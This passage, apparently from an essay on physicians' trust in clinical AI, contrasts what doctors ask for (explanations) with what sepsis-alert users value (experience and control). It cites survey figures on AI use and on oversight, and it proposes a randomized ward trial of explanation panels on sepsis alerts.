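Professionals therefore end up using somewhat different things from those they request. The physicians of 1981 put explanation first, while TREWS users talked about experience, endorsement and control. The American Medical Association's survey *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025) found that 66% of physicians used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Asked which regulatory step would most increase their trust, 47% chose more oversight.

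These answers may be less contradictory than they look. A doctor who has never used a program has no track record to judge it by, so she asks for reasons. After a hundred alerts, she can judge it by how often it was right, and the reasons may matter less to her. But this is a guess, because the surveys and interviews involved different people, questions and decades.

A hospital could test the effect of explanations by adding an explanation panel to its sepsis alerts on a randomly chosen half of its wards, while keeping the alerts, training and workflow the same on every ward. After a year, it could compare how often staff in each group accepted false alerts and dismissed true ones, and check whether the difference between the groups shrank as staff gained experience.
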